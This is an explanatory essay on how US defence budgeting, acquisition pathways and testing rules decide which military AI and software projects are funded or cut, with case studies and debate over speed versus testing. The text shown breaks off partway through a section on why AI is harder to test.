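# How defence procurement priorities decide which military AI and software projects are funded or cut

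## How military AI and software is funded, tested and cancelled

Defence procurement is the process by which a government decides what its armed forces need, finds the money and buys it. Military AI and software go through the same process as ships, aircraft and ammunition. These systems include programs that pick out vehicles in drone footage, steer uncrewed boats, plan operations or draft reports for staff officers. Governments receive more proposals than they can pay for, so they choose based on how soon troops could use a system, what evidence shows that it works, what it costs and whether the seller restricts its use. Officials disagree about how to rank these criteria, and the ranking strongly influences which projects grow and which end.

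The United States spends more on its military than any other country and publishes more than most about how it does so. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense requested $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, development and testing for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. (The department is also known as the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Trump administration has also called it the Department of War.) A request has to pass through several more stages before anyone can sign a contract with the money.

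### From a stated need to a permanent budget

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, an older guide, divides acquisition into three steps: identifying a need, establishing a budget and acquiring the system. Under the rules it describes, an Army command that wanted software to mark vehicles in drone video would have sent its request through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, a formal review of military requirements. GovWin's *What to Know about the New Defense Acquisition Transformation Strategy* reports that the Pentagon is now eliminating that system. Congress has also changed the senior council that oversaw joint requirements and created a new post, the portfolio acquisition executive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

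The statement of need for software can now be very short. Albon's article *In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change* quotes the Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, on replacing 3,000 pages of requirements with three sentences from a user.

The next step is a prototype contract. The Pentagon often awards these through a "commercial solutions opening", a competition that its Defense Innovation Unit designed for companies new to military work. *Software Acquisition*, from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, sets out the stages. A company sends a brief of at most five pages or fifteen slides, then pitches in person and, if invited, writes a full proposal. The winner signs an "other transaction" agreement, a contract outside most ordinary federal purchasing rules. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award the production contract to the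 same company without another competition. Rivals therefore get their main chance to compete at the start, when the Pentagon has the least evidence about how the products perform.

An office pays for a prototype with money it already has. To last, the vehicle-marking tool needs its own line in the president's annual budget request, so the Army has to choose it over other things it wants. The budget schedule makes this slow for software. The Pentagon sent Congress its line-by-line request for fiscal 2027 in April 2026. A tool that was shown to work that summer would have to wait for the fiscal 2028 request, and that money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest.

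Congress then considers two bills. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and approves programmes but does not fund them. The appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on appropriations, their subcommittees hold hearings, receive a share of the total and draft the text, which the full committee can amend. The two bills often differ. The Congressional Research Service found that, for a selected group of weapons in fiscal 2027, the House voted to authorise $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested in ordinary funding, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less.

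After appropriation, the Pentagon "obligates" the money by signing a contract and spends it when it pays the bills. A headline about a billion-dollar AI programme may refer to any of these stages, and the sums can differ greatly.

Congress usually approves the Pentagon's annual funding late. The Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 either in a shutdown or under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends last year's funding, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception. This can stop a new AI project outright, though it does little harm to an old programme with a steady budget. Fiscal 2027 also began under a continuing resolution,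 which runs to 11 December, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

A project that gets through all this becomes a programme of record, with its own approved line in the budget and a manager responsible for it. Troops may be using the software well before then, under a prototype agreement or a subscription that a single command pays for, so wide use doesn't guarantee a permanent budget.

### Kinds of money, and why software fits them badly

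Congress appropriates money for particular purposes, and officials cannot freely spend it on others. Procurement money buys lasting assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement gives the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine as examples. Research money pays for invention, development and testing. Operations and maintenance money covers recurring costs such as fuel, training, repairs and many software subscriptions.

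These categories suit a submarine, which engineers design, a shipyard builds and the Navy then maintains. The vehicle-marking tool doesn't go through these stages in order. Its makers may retrain the model every month as the enemy changes its camouflage, and each release is partly development, partly a new product and partly upkeep. A manager with only one kind of money has to assign the release to one of these categories before paying for it.

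The Pentagon has so far responded with a pilot budget code for software and digital technology. It added the code, 6.8, in its fiscal 2021 request to a list of research funding codes that ran from 6.1, for basic research, to 6.7, for the development of systems already in operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on research funding. CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, describes 6.8 as a single-appropriation pilot and gives the example of an Army office that defends the service's networks. Department of Defense budget tables show about $1.6 billion for the code in fiscal 2026, including nearly $0.5 billion in one-time funds, compared with $69 billion for operational system development.

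Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most software for military headquarters is still paid for from operations and maintenance accounts. An AI planning tool therefore competes with flying hours and repairs for the same money, and in 2026 the war with Iran drained those accounts. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such tools, and he discloses that the company would gain from the dedicated AI software funding he proposes. His interest is more reason to be wary of the proposal than to doubt the budget pressure, since the head of the Navy publicly described cuts to exercises and flight hours.

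Two fixes are under discussion. A 2026 draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a section on reforming how the Pentagon plans and budgets for software. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, has the broader aim of letting programme leaders shift money to new technology or to fix problems "without congressional approval". Managers would no longer have to wait a year for the right kind of money, but Congress would lose some of its control over what the money buys.

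### The base budget and reconciliation

Most defence money comes through the base budget, which Congress appropriates in the annual defence spending bill. That bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Reconciliation is a procedure for one-time spending that needs only a simple Senate majority, although both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution. Official documents call base-budget money "discretionary" and reconciliation money "mandatory".

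In 2025, Congress used reconciliation to add money for the Pentagon for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The law provided about $156 billion. The armed services committees drafted the defence part, rather than the appropriators who write ordinary spending bills, and Congress did not attach the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. The Senate Appropriations Committee recorded $26.6 billion in shortfalls where the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request and the law did not match.

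For fiscal 2027 the administration went further, seeking $1.15 trillion through the base budget and $350 billion through reconciliation. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said one-time money suited one-time increases and gave the department more flexibility over when to commit it. CSIS notes that the White House also wanted to avoid matching increases for civilian programmes. About $103 billion of the $350 billion was for a category that includes AI, low-cost autonomous systems and defences against drones, and the Pentagon placed its largest drone request there as well.

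A project that depends on reconciliation has two extra risks, because Congress may never pass the bill and the money comes only once if it does. Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* that the House adopted a framework with only $60 billion for defence and that the Senate held no vote before the November 2026 elections. On 12 November, President Trump was still urging senators to move the full sum before Democrats took control of Congress in January. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that continuing resolutions do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation, and that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. According to the committee's *Defense, 2027*, its bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request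 into yearly funding.

### Standard and rapid routes

The budget determines whether a project has money. Separate rules, called acquisition pathways, govern how the Pentagon manages the project and what evidence the project needs along the way. The standard process, "major capability acquisition", has formal milestones. Rapid acquisition routes skip parts of that process.

| Route | Who approves | How long it takes | Compulsory tests |
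|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process | A "milestone decision authority", at each major decision point | Over 12 years on average to a first capability | Operational testing, on a plan that the Pentagon's testing office approves for major programmes; live-fire testing where it applies; cybersecurity testing |
| Middle tier of acquisition | A decision authority, normally in the military service | Five years at most, by design | Cybersecurity testing; other tests as the programme's own strategy sets out |
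| Software pathway | A decision authority, by signed memorandum, with no spending threshold | No fixed schedule; a review of value at least once a year | Repeated testing under a test strategy; cybersecurity testing |
| Other transaction agreement | The official with authority to sign it | Whatever the parties agree | Those of the route the project follows |

The durations come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. They are not directly comparable, because the 12-year average covers the costliest weapons, including submarines and missiles, and a video-analysis tool should take less time on any route. Troops may also have nothing usable when the five-year limit is reached. GAO found programmes that finished their time in the middle tier with nothing ready to field, and of 40 programmes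 that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies.

The software pathway dates from 2020. Albon reported that about 82 programmes were using it in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the default for software. A standard programme sets a baseline for cost, schedule and performance at the start, and auditors measure it against those figures for years afterwards. The Defense Acquisition University strongly discourages baselines on the software pathway because requirements should change as users learn what they need. Instead, programmes undergo a "value assessment" at least once a year to judge whether they are meeting users' needs or should "pivot or cease". This is sensible practice for software, but it leaves outsiders without fixed figures for judging whether a programme is late or over budget.

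### Three approvals that are easy to confuse

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes the main types of trial. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults in the design. In operational testing, the government finds out whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full production or deployment. (Live-fire testing, which measures how well a weapon kills and how well it survives being hit, matters less for software.)

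A developmental test of the vehicle-marking tool might run it on stored footage and count the trucks it misses. An operational test would have ordinary analysts use it in bad weather, over a poor data link, with a commander demanding an answer. A program can do well in the first test and fail the second, for instance because tired analysts stop checking its output.

An authorisation to operate is a security approval. A designated official examines how well a system resists intrusion and protects its data, accepts the remaining risk, and permits the system to run on a military network. When a company announces that its AI product has received this authorisation, it has shown that the product is secure enough to connect, but not that it works. A tool that mistakes buses for trucks can be authorised, while one that finds trucks perfectly can sit unused for months because it lacks authorisation.

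The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "testing office" in the table above) oversees operational testing. By law it sets policy for operational testing, monitors and reviews live-fire tests, and approves the operational test plans of every major defence acquisition programme. It reports its findings to the secretary and to Congress. It cannot cancel a programme, but it has influence because it decides what counts as an adequate test and gives the results to the people who control funding.

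Under the fiscal 2020 authorisation act, software on the software pathway does not count as a major programme, whatever its cost, unless a senior acquisition official directs otherwise. The automatic duty to approve test plans therefore does not apply to it, although the director can choose to bring other programmes under the office's oversight. Pentagon policy still requires cybersecurity testing on every pathway, according to GAO. The distinction between the office's legal duties and its customary work became more important in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that no statute requires.

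### How a project ends

Few projects end with a public announcement that the technology failed. There are five common endings, and different people control each of them.

- The government terminates the contract. A contracting officer signs the termination, sometimes on orders from far above. The need may survive, and another company may get the work.
- The request drops to zero. The military service, the secretary or the White House budget office can leave a project out of the president's request. Congress can put it back: the Pentagon proposed ending the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, and committees in both chambers moved to fund it for fiscal 2027 anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service.
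- Congress declines to fund it. The appropriators can cut a line however strongly the Pentagon supports it. For a new project under a continuing resolution, they need only do nothing.
- A prototype never finds a permanent budget. Nobody has to decide this. The agreement expires, no service has made room for the product in its request, and the work stops. People in the trade call the gap between prototype and programme of record the "valley of death".
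- Another programme absorbs it. Pentagon leaders can merge offices and budgets, as they did in late 2025 when the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, an initiative to field drones in large numbers.

These endings are hard to tell apart from outside, because a programme's disappearance from a list is weak evidence that its funding stopped and even weaker evidence of why. For example, four programmes that GAO had selected for its 2026 review dropped out of the individual assessments. The Pentagon had cancelled two of them, the M-10 Booker armoured vehicle and an air-launched anti-ship missile. The other two, which handle satellite navigation and satellite ground systems, had moved to the software pathway and were continuing.

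At nearly all of these stages, someone has to rank speed, proof, cost and control, and there are four competing views on how to rank them. Advocates of speed would fund whatever troops can use soonest and improve it in service. Advocates of proof before purchase would hold back large orders until independent trials show that a system works for the people who will depend on it. Advocates of human control would pay only for systems that operators can understand, direct and stop. Advocates of steady annual funding would put the money in the base budget, where Congress can examine each line and companies can count on funding for the next year.

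## The case for speed: fund what can be fielded now

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, regard slow buying as itself a danger to troops. Michael told senators in May 2026 that if the United States loses its technological advantage, "American servicemembers will pay the price in combat", according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). Advocates of speed want deaths caused by delay to count as well as deaths caused by tools that fail. Their argument is persuasive partly because the military investigates when a new tool fails and people die, but there is usually nothing to investigate when people die because a useful tool was still waiting for approval, and the official who held it up never has to explain the delay.

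Advocates of speed also point to rivals. Michael put the American lead over China in AI at 6 to 12 months. He said Chinese developers were copying American models for a fraction of the price and removing their safeguards, and that the Chinese Communist Party could direct its AI industry to build whatever it wanted. The American lead is in company laboratories, so it does troops little good if the Pentagon takes two years to get a model to an analyst. But a lead of 6 to 12 months leaves time for a few weeks of testing, so the race is a better argument against slow purchasing than against testing.

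The third argument for speed is that the buying system is poorly suited to AI. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office (the Chief Digital and AI Office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026), told GovCIO Media & Research that the system suits building aircraft carriers in ten years rather than AI systems in six months. Stanley (2026) said in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that programmes of record had too often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival or solved the wrong problems".

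His example of a better approach is Project Maven. In 2017 intelligence analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video, and Maven's engineers built models to flag objects of interest. The models alone were not enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens. So the team placed engineers inside military units and rebuilt the tools around how people there made decisions. The current product is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-supported software for intelligence, targeting and command.

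Stanley argues that the war with Iran proved the approach. In the House session transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, he credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures are good evidence that forces relied on the software in combat. They don't show how many of the targets were the right ones, or how many the same forces would have struck without it, so Stanley's conclusion that "the question now is not whether it works" goes too far. He also describes Maven as a seven-year journey. Its history supports putting engineers beside users and improving a product for years, but provides much less evidence on whether to buy new models within weeks of their release.

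The military services have adopted versions of the same view. Michael told senators that the Pentagon tried LUCAS, a low-cost drone, in the theatre of war and then sped up its development to make it a programme of record, which reverses the usual order. Chris Manning, an Army research official, said at the same hearing that the Army puts speed above perfection in a new programme. Under that programme, the Army must also "validate the demand signal" with soldiers before it invests on a large scale. This is more careful than Hegseth's slogans suggest, because a cheap trial comes before the large order.

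Long-term research gets somewhat lower priority under this ranking. The Army requested $2.77 billion for science and technology in fiscal 2027, about 11 percent more than the year before, but it cut basic research and left more autonomy work to commercial investors. The Navy requested about 5 percent less, partly because it moved money from technology development to prototyping. These are requests, and Congress has recently approved more than was requested. For fiscal 2026, it enacted over $4 billion for Army science and technology after the Army had requested $2.48 billion.

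### The March 2025 software memo

Hegseth first turned the preference for speed into a purchasing rule on 6 March 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025). He made the software pathway the preferred route for all software development, in both weapons and business systems. For programmes on that pathway still in the planning phase, he made commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements the default way to find and pay suppliers, wherever the law allows them.

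In 2025 Hegseth made the default a short competition followed by a flexible agreement, on a route that discourages fixed baselines for cost and schedule. Managers could already use all of these, and he added no money or legal powers, but cautious officials tend to follow the default.

The memo also bars Pentagon components from adding their own restrictive guidance on this point unless a statute requires it. This may matter more than the default itself, because in a large bureaucracy each headquarters often adds a form or review that narrows a permission granted at the top. The ban blocks the sensible reviews as well as the useless ones.

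### The January 2026 AI strategy as a set of funding rules

Ten months later, Hegseth moved from how the Pentagon buys software to which AI it should buy. The AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 directs the military to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda dated that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Three days later, he presented the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, where he said, "Speed wins; speed dominates" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

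Much of the memorandum concerns who gets money and on what grounds, though it gives few dollar figures. Hegseth planned to pay for the acceleration from existing AI programmes, the 2025 reconciliation law and a reserve of withheld budget funds. Some of this funding is one-time, although he describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future".

The plan centres on seven Pace-Setting Projects, each with a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organisation. The leaders show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael. Hegseth gave them six months, until 9 July 2026, for a first demonstration by the military users who would take over the product. He also told every military department, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three more projects to follow soon after. The AI office ranks those by "speed and impact".

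The AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth makes this "a primary procurement criterion". He argues that models improve too quickly for troops to be using versions that are months old. The rule favours companies whose products already run on secure government networks over small firms that have a better model for one military task but no quick way onto those networks.

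The rule also gives the Pentagon less of an edge over China than it seems to. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that adversaries can extract the logic of the publicly released models beneath Pentagon systems without breaking into those systems. Michael made the same complaint about Chinese copying. Any lasting advantage would then have to come from military data, integration and users' skill, which a new model on day 30 does not provide.

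Hegseth set a second "primary" criterion for models, called "objectivity", and gave the AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for it. He wants to exclude models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. Checking a supplier's model for factual accuracy is reasonable, but he leaves the AI office to decide what counts as ideological. He also doesn't explain which criterion prevails if the newest model scores badly on objectivity. In the same paragraph, he orders "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts, so that sellers' usage policies cannot limit lawful military applications.

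The AI office must create metrics for how much people use a system after it is bought and how it affects missions. Decisions about later funding and retirement are supposed to rest "principally" on these metrics. The Pace-Setting Projects also report how quickly they deploy and update. Hegseth compares this to a market in which small teams compete and receive resources according to their results.

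The Pentagon's director of cost assessment also reviews military exercises and experiments for "resourcing adjustment" if they do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy. A commander who wants to rehearse fighting with the networks down now has a financial reason to add an AI component, whether or not it helps the training.

In the last rule, Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside security authorisations, contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. A Barrier Removal Board under Michael meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, referring other disputes to more senior officials. The board therefore cannot waive tests that Congress wrote into law, but it can waive the rest, including many of those for programmes on the software pathway. Hegseth had applied the same distinction to the testing office in 2025.

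### When delay is the greater risk

Hegseth justifies all these rules in one sentence of the strategy, writing that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, and because the passage is about cycle times, he may partly have meant agreement among offices. The claim matters most if he meant what researchers mean, because it would then justify fielding systems whose behaviour is not yet fully reliable.

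A simple calculation shows when the claim holds. Suppose a tool brings a benefit *b* for every month that troops have it, and a test would delay it by *m* months. The test has a probability *p* of catching a serious flaw, which would otherwise cause harm *h*. Fielding the tool at once is better when

*b* × *m* > *p* × *h*

In an example with invented values, a tool that drafts routine reports brings 10 units of benefit a month, so a three-month test forgoes 30 units. If the test has a 20 percent chance of catching a flaw that would do 50 units of harm, it prevents an expected 10 units of harm, and Hegseth is right that fielding at once is better. A tool that proposes targets might bring 100 units of benefit a month but risk 5,000 units of harm. With the same test and the same chance of catching a flaw, waiting forgoes 300 units of benefit but prevents an expected 1,000 units of harm, so testing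 first is better. If the chance were 5 percent, the test would prevent only 250 units, and fielding at once would again be better.

So the answer depends on the tool, and for dangerous tools it depends heavily on *p*, which officials mostly learn by testing. Hegseth's sentence applies the same answer to every case in advance. That is sensible for office software, but it is a poor rule for anything that helps choose targets.

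Advocates of speed answer that use in the field is itself a test. The strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days and quick updates. This works where users can see the mistakes, as when a clerk notices a garbled paragraph, but an analyst who accepts a wrong identification may never find out. Wide deployment also makes a flaw affect more users, because one model can serve the whole department. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add a security problem. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) warned about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" that adversaries could attack.

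In 2025 the Air Force inspector general reviewed an earlier speed-first organisation, the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites in quick batches. A Naval Postgraduate School newsletter (2025) reports that the inspectors were largely positive about the agency's culture and growth, but warned that an "operational speed (at all costs) mentality" could leave risks "undetected or misunderstood".

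In May 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked Michael how the country could keep its values and still win the race. He talked about chips, power, capital and the theft of American models. Addressing those issues could extend the lead, but it would not settle what the Pentagon should do with a system that is useful but not yet trustworthy.

### What usage and speed metrics reward

Consider two invented projects that compete for the same money. Draft Helper writes routine documents. Mine Finder helps sailors detect sea mines.

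| | Draft Helper | Mine Finder |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 200,000 | 300 |
| Days from contract to first use | 20 | 210 |
| Days between updates | 14 | 60 |
| Benefit | Saves each user half an hour a month | Finds 90 mines in 100; older equipment finds 70 |

Draft Helper scores higher than Mine Finder on usage and on both measures of speed. It saves 100,000 hours of staff time a month. Mine Finder does nothing in a month without mines. In a strait with 100 mines, it leaves 10 in the water instead of 30, but a usage count would show only a few hundred people logging in for a few days.

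Usage can also rise for bad reasons. Suppose a faulty update makes Draft Helper's answers worse, so people ask again and monthly prompts climb from two million to three million. A commander can also raise usage by ordering everyone to log in once a week, even if the tool doesn't help them.

These metrics are still useful because they expose software that nobody uses, which can go unnoticed for years in a programme with a steady budget and a long list of requirements. Hegseth also asked for measures of mission impact, which could save Mine Finder. But to learn that it finds 90 mines rather than 70, someone has to lay known mines, run both systems with ordinary sailors and compare the results, which is very close to operational testing. If the AI office takes mission impact seriously, it will need much of the work that the strategy lists as a blocker.

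Counting users is easier, as the Pentagon's own figures show. In *Science and Technology Posture*, his written statement to the House, Michael (2026) reported that GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, had attracted over 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in five months. That averages about nine prompts per user per month, which is modest for a tool he presents as a transformation, though the average must combine heavy users with people who tried it once.

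Other figures from the same hearing don't match. Stanley wrote that there were 60,000 AI agents, while Michael said there were 100,000. Stanley's written statement also gave 45 days as the shortest time for awarding a contract, but he told members it was six days. The gaps may come from different cut-off dates or definitions, such as whether to count agents that have been built but not deployed, but figures meant to guide funding need fixed definitions.

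Michael's best example, which comes closer to measuring impact, is an operations order that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps wrote with GenAI.mil for an exercise. Such orders normally took six to nine months, but nine writers finished this one in six weeks. The saving in labour is large even if the comparison is rough. Michael did not say how good the order was.

Popularity has misled the Pentagon before. Its analytics platform, Advana, grew so much that it became a "victim of its own success", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the AI office's second-ranking official, said that many of Advana's tools had value for their users but may not have served the wider department. The Pentagon split the platform into three programmes, which it would have had little reason to do based on usage alone.

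### What the projects had shown by July 2026 and since

GenAI.mil is the clearest success among the seven projects, but Hegseth had announced it in December 2025, a month before he issued the strategy. In May 2026 Federal News Network described it as the one project that the AI office had rolled out. *Agent Network* (2026), from Potomac Officers Club, a company that runs events for defence contractors, surveyed all seven projects that summer. The table combines its account with the testimony of Stanley and Michael.

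| Project | Aim | Results in these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI, including drone swarms | A January 2026 trial in which troops sent four small drones, some with explosives, at inflatable tanks |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support | A public launch in June; no performance figures |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-enabled simulation | None |
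| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | None |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" rather than fixed postures | None |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million personnel | Over 1.4 million users by May |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building office AI agents | None of its own, though staff had built many agents on GenAI.mil |

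Swarm Forge was due for a much larger trial, called Crucible, in June. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was inviting companies to take part, and the AI office chose 25 of them. Potomac Officers Club's article ahead of a late-August event still described the trial as scheduled and gave no outcome.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in late June, about two weeks before the six-month deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the core technology, and three regional commands are the first partners. The Pentagon says the agents make no targeting or strike decisions and will undergo rigorous testing. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*,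 noted continuing concerns about the agents' power and governance. The launch is only weak evidence that commanders make better decisions with the product.

Some of the missing results may be classified, and officials may have seen more at the monthly reviews. Stanley offered to brief the House subcommittee on each project. But outsiders cannot tell whether the promised metrics have yet led to a change in any project's funding.

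By November the AI office disclosed even less about its work. It became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, following a presidential order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes," Stanley said in the announcement (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Eleven days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office had removed basic details of its priorities and structure from its website. The leadership page named only two people, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running the Maven Smart System. Hegseth had promised single accountable leaders and "transparent metrics for results". Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that it matters who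 runs a programme like Maven.

### What NSPM-11 added

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which extends the preference for speed, with conditions, to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. That reading fits two of the memorandum's four "pillars", adoption and adaptation, which require agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available "without delay". The other two pillars are assurance and accountability.

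To meet the assurance requirement, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. A controllable system is one that people can monitor, along with its results, and correct when needed, a looser standard than requiring a person's approval before it acts. Agencies must also test and validate their systems and ensure that no company can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.

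Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance with the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. Trump also forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy organisation, dismissed the references to constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism has some weight because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

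Assurance could still affect funding through contracts. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Those policies cover reliability and freedom from a vendor's control, so a company that kept supplying unreliable AI could in principle lose its contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

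Much depends on standards that did not exist when Trump signed. He gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. A planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress. The Pace-Setting Projects had to give their first demonstrations by 9 July, almost three months before the testing methods were due.

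## The case for proof before purchase

Advocates of proof before purchase want the Pentagon to decide how to test a system, run the tests, and only then commit large sums. GAO was arguing for this before the Pentagon's testing office existed, and some procurement lawyers now apply the argument to AI. GAO accepts prototypes and small first orders, but objects to bulk purchases of systems that have been judged only by the people who built them or manage their budgets.

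### Why Congress created the testing office

The M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam, was one of two weapons that helped persuade Congress to act in 1983, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. (DOT&E is the testing office's abbreviation.) Time's *Defense Powder Pains*, a report from the war years, blamed gunpowder that left a dirty residue in the rifle's fast-moving parts. James Fallows, in a 1981 article excerpted on the history site Bunk, called it a rifle that soldiers' superiors "knew would fail when put to the test". If he was right, the Army already knew about the problem, and soldiers lacked someone outside the Army with the authority to act on it.

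The other weapon was the Sergeant York, a radar-directed gun meant to protect forward troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and to field the first in six and a half years. To save time, it scheduled less testing before production than usual. After the contractor delivered a prototype that the Army found unacceptable, the Army dropped its plans for independent reliability tests, according to GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983). The contractor and the Army's project manager jointly ran some tests instead.

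The contract added to the pressure. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) explains that the Army could buy at fixed prices if it ordered by set dates, whatever the tests had shown by then. It ordered 146 guns at a target price of about $789 million. Realistic trials came only in 1985, in the fourth year of production. In controlled tests that spring, the gun had met 141 of the 163 contract specifications checked. In the realistic trials, the testing office judged it ineffective at air defence and too often out of action to be suitable for combat. The Army interpreted the same trials more favourably and thought the gun much better than the weapon it was replacing. The defense secretary agreed with the testing office and cancelled the programme that August, after 64 guns had been delivered.

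This case gives only mixed support to the claim, sometimes made by advocates of testing, that haste makes programmes late. When the programme ended, the Army expected to field the gun ten years after starting, which was far behind plan, but seven comparable Army weapons had taken 12 years on average. GAO also could not separate the harm done by the rushed schedule from the ordinary difficulty of the engineering. The case is much better evidence that a contractor can meet 86 percent of the specifications, under a generous warranty, and still deliver a gun that doesn't do its job, because the warranty covered the specifications and not performance in battle.

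Congress passed the law in September 1983, after the Army had decided to produce the gun but before the final trials. It placed the office outside the organisations that buy weapons, and it barred full production of a major system until the director had reported on whether the tests were adequate and the system worked. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), testimony given that June, had warned that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with "little or no knowledge" of how they performed. Support crossed party lines. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, by Foelber and Hamm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, said the government must be willing to cancel weapons that fail. In *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), a Senate speech, Pryor, a Democrat who co-wrote the law, compared the old arrangement to students grading their own exams.

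Pryor spoke because a House committee wanted to abolish the office. Complaints about the office began soon after it was created. An advisory panel on acquisition law concluded in 1993 that the office demanded unnecessary oversight and excessive detail, and programme managers told GAO that much of the extra testing was a poor use of time and money. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* had already found in 1988 that the tests the office supervised were still too weak and tended to make the weapons look better than they were.

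By the time of GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), which examined 13 weapons, the auditors thought the office was making trials more realistic and thorough. In one example, the office insisted that the Army test its new Apache helicopter against a company of the older model. The new one recorded 300 "instances of lethality" to the old one's 75, and no friendly-fire incidents to the old one's 34. Army officials could use these numbers to make a strong case to Congress for funding, and they would not have had them without the side-by-side trial.

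### Why AI is harder to test than a gun

The 1983 law works by delaying full production, but software has no production line. Once an official approves an AI model for a network, extra copies cost almost nothing, and the whole department can be using it within days. The Army could stop at 64 guns, but a software manager has to create a similar stopping point deliberately, for example by limiting the number of users until results come in.

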